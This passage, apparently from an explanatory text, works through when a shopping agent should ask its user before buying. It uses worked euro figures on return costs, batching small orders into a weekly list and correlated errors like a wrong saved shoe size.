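The agent can sometimes tell that a purchase is hard to undo without knowing all the terms. Canonaco and colleagues describe a test that estimates the cost of undoing an action by using a simplified version of the problem, which never overstates that cost. If the estimate is above the user's limit, the real cost must be too.

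For example, suppose the user will pay up to €20 to undo a purchase, and returning a sofa costs at least €80 in postage. The agent can ask about the sofa without reading the rest of the return policy. But an estimate below €20 doesn't prove that the user can return the sofa for that amount, so the test can't show that asking is unnecessary.

### Many small mistakes

Even when the agent knows the terms, small refundable mistakes can add up. Suppose it places 300 small orders a year, averaging €6, and gets 5% wrong. If a return takes ten minutes of the user's time, worth €5, most people would keep a wrong €6 item. They would lose about €90 a year on purchases they could have returned.

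The earlier rule would miss this because it applies to each order separately. Asking about a €6 order is worth about €0.27 and costs €1, so the agent never asks. That is better than asking every time, since 300 questions would cost €300 and prevent about €81 of losses.

Asking about several orders at once is a better solution. The agent could hold the week's small orders until Friday and show the user one list of about six items. If each list costs the user €1 to read, this would cost €52 a year and prevent the same €81 of losses. It would work for orders that can wait until Friday, such as batteries, but not for milk.

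The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent, but many could have the same cause. If the agent has saved the wrong shoe size, every pair it buys will be wrong. After the first return, it should find out what went wrong and ask before buying shoes again. If it doesn't, a limit on the number of purchases would help. A budget that refills after each refund wouldn't help much, because the agent could keep ordering and returning the wrong size all year without ever having more than €200 outstanding.
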